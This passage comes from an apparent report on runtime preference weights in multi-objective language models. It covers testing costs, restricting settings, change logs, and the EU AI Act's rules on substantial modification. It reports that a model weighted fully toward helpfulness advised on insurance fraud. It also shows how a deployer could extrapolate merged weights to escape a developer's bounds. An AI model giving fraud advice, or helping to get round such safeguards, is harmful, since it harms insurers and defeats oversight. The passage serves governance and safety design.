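Every user shares the same matrices, and only the multipliers $w_i$ differ. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the two adapters add only about 0.8 per cent to the number of multiplications. The actual slowdown could be larger, because graphics cards handle many small operations inefficiently. If everybody uses the same setting, the deployer can merge the mixed adapters into the base model once and avoid the extra computation. Models that read their preference weights from the prompt also avoid it, since their parameters never change.

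The difficulty arises with personal preferences, such as how much humour a user wants. When a setting balances groups that share a resource, it has to be the same for everyone. For example, two participants in a telephone programme can't each choose how the health workers divide their calls.

### The number of settings to test

With preference weights in steps of a tenth, the number of settings for *N* rewards is

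$$\binom{N+9}{N-1}.$$

As mentioned earlier, there are 11 settings for two rewards and 286 for four. With ten rewards, there are 92,378. Karouzos and Aletras used 1,354 test prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, or 14,894 answers across 11 settings. The same test would take about 387,000 answers with four rewards and 125 million with ten.

Even with three rewards, Lin and colleagues tested only 36 of the 66 possible settings. They tested all 30 that gave at least one reward no weight, but only six of the 36 that gave weight to all three. A deployer who wants to balance three groups would normally choose a setting that gives weight to all three rewards.

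Random sampling can help. If 300 randomly chosen settings all pass a developer's tests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 settings would fail. With ten rewards, however, 1 in 100 is still more than 900 settings, and a deployer might prefer one of those. The sample would also have only about a 3 per cent chance of including any of the ten settings that put all the weight on one reward. Developers should deliberately add these extreme settings to the sample, because a model is most likely to neglect something important there.

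The exponent is a single number regardless of how many people there are, so testing 21 exponents on 1,354 prompts takes about 28,000 answers whether there are two groups or ten. But ten equal groups would have only about 135 prompts each, which may be too few to measure the worst-off group's reward reliably at low exponents.

### Limiting what a deployer can choose

Some settings are dangerous even if the model follows them perfectly. When Lin and colleagues asked a model for help with insurance fraud and put all the preference weight on helpfulness, the model suggested exaggerating claims and creating a fake identity. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused and warned of fines and jail.

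The better the setting works, the more harm a deployer can cause this way. In the LambdaMix experiments, the average harmlessness score varied across the settings by 4.9 points on Olmo 3, 2.0 on Qwen3.5-9B and 0.3 on Qwen3-4B. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful output before deployment and restricting them where necessary.

The simplest restriction is a bounded range, such as a harmlessness weight of at least 0.3. It rules out the most obvious misuse and reduces the amount of testing needed. With four rewards, requiring a weight of at least 0.1 on each cuts the number of settings from 286 to 84, and requiring at least 0.2 cuts it to 10. But the developer again makes part of the value judgement before deployment. For example, a rule that *p* can't exceed 0 stops a deployer from choosing the utilitarian average, which some people would defend on principle.

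A bound on the setting also doesn't guarantee a minimum outcome. On the curved frontier used earlier, if the developer caps group 1's preference weight at 0.5, group 2 gets at least 2.24. If circumstances change so that the most group 2 can get falls from 5 to 2, group 2's reward can fall to 0.39 under the same cap. The developer could instead set a minimum for the group's measured reward, but someone would have to keep measuring it. With language models, the worst answer may not be at the end of the range. On the marketing question described earlier, LambdaMix gave the most harmful of its three answers at equal weights.

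Bounds are also easy to evade if the deployer holds the parameters. A deployer with the separate LambdaMix adapters can mix them in any proportion. Supplying only merged models helps, but two of them are enough to reconstruct the rest when there are two rewards, because the parameters change in a straight line with the setting. From models merged at harmlessness weights of 0.3 and 0.7, a deployer could compute the model for a weight of zero:

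$$W(0) = W(0.3) - 0.75\,\big[W(0.7) - W(0.3)\big].$$

A developer can enforce a range of settings more reliably by hosting the model and accepting only settings within that range. This gives the developer more power over the deployer, and a public body may not want a company to control how its benefits system treats different groups.

Restricting who can change the setting is a separate safeguard. A chatbot company might let users adjust humour or length, which mostly affect themselves, but keep control of harmlessness, which protects other people, such as an insurer that would lose money if the chatbot helped a user commit fraud. A health programme might require a committee to approve any change in the exponent. Either rule prevents one employee from quietly changing the balance, but approval takes time when needs change suddenly. Approval also protects the people affected only if the committee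 is accountable to them.

A log of changes to the setting lets an auditor check whether a group's results worsened after a change. A useful entry records the setting, the model version, the time, who made the change and why, which takes almost no storage. Logging can't undo harm, and it achieves little if only the deployer can read the log. When users choose their own settings, the log may also reveal private preferences. Recording only the initial setting isn't always enough, because a system such as MATO changes its weights while it writes the answer, and a preference-conditioned policy can receive new weights in the middle of a task.

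Retesting catches problems that bounds and logs miss, such as a setting that stopped working after an update. A model can need retesting even when nobody has changed it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before an operation and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the supplier recalibrates the first system, the second may perform worse because its inputs no longer match those it was tested on. Changing the first system's preference weights could have the same effect.

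A runtime setting is meant to let the deployer adjust quickly, which retesting everything after each change would prevent. A practical compromise is to test the whole permitted range once, let the deployer move freely within it, and repeat the tests when the model, the prompts or the connected systems change. This relies on thorough initial tests, which are realistic for one exponent or two preference weights but much harder for ten.

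### Whether a new setting counts as a modification under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, education and access to essential services. Before selling one, the provider, usually the developer, must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

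Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. On this wording, a change within a range that the provider declared and assessed in advance is not a substantial modification.

Suppose a recruitment tool has a preference weight for applicants' experience, and its provider has assessed the tool for weights from 0.3 to 0.7. An employer who moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 stays within the assessment, but one who finds a way to set it to 0.9 makes an unforeseen change. That change is substantial if it affects compliance, for example by making the tool less accurate for younger applicants. A slider that reaches 0.9 would not by itself show that the provider had assessed that setting.

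The law is less settled than the definition suggests. Schnurr discusses a very similar case, in which a personnel department uses the vendor's configuration interface to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for a shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. He leaves open whether it is a substantial modification or whether a sufficiently broad initial assessment could cover it. When he wrote in June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies with an interest in the answer, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. He takes sole responsibility for the paper's views.

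One argument against the permissive reading comes from Article 43(4). According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented "shall not constitute a substantial modification", but this covers only systems that "continue to learn" after release. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes such systems as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions, which a frozen model does not do when its deployer moves a setting. A strict regulator could infer that lawmakers meant to exempt planned changes only in learning systems. But Article 3(23) already excludes foreseen changes for every system, so a frozen model doesn't need the special exemption. This second argument seems stronger because it rests on the definition of substantial modification, but a cautious provider would still document the permitted range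 and the test results across it.

The deployer bears most of the consequences of getting this wrong. Under Article 25(1)(b), whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment, even if only the deployer will keep using the system. For most of the listed uses apart from biometrics, the provider does the assessment without an outside body, which makes the procedure less costly but a weaker check on a deployer who wants a particular setting.

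Article 25(1)(c) imposes the same duties when a new purpose makes a system high-risk. An employer who turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, whatever its setting. Declaring a range of settings would not prevent this.

A 2026 amending law helps deployers who become providers. The text, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The amendment did not change the definition in Article 3(23) or the triggers in Article 25(1).

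None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the start date for uses such as recruitment and essential services has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment frameworks among the reasons for amending the Act.

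Until then, providers can decide how wide a range of settings to assess. Schnurr notes that this choice determines who pays for later assessments. A provider who declares a wide range pays for more testing at the start, but if the range is narrow, deployers who need a setting outside it must pay for a new assessment.
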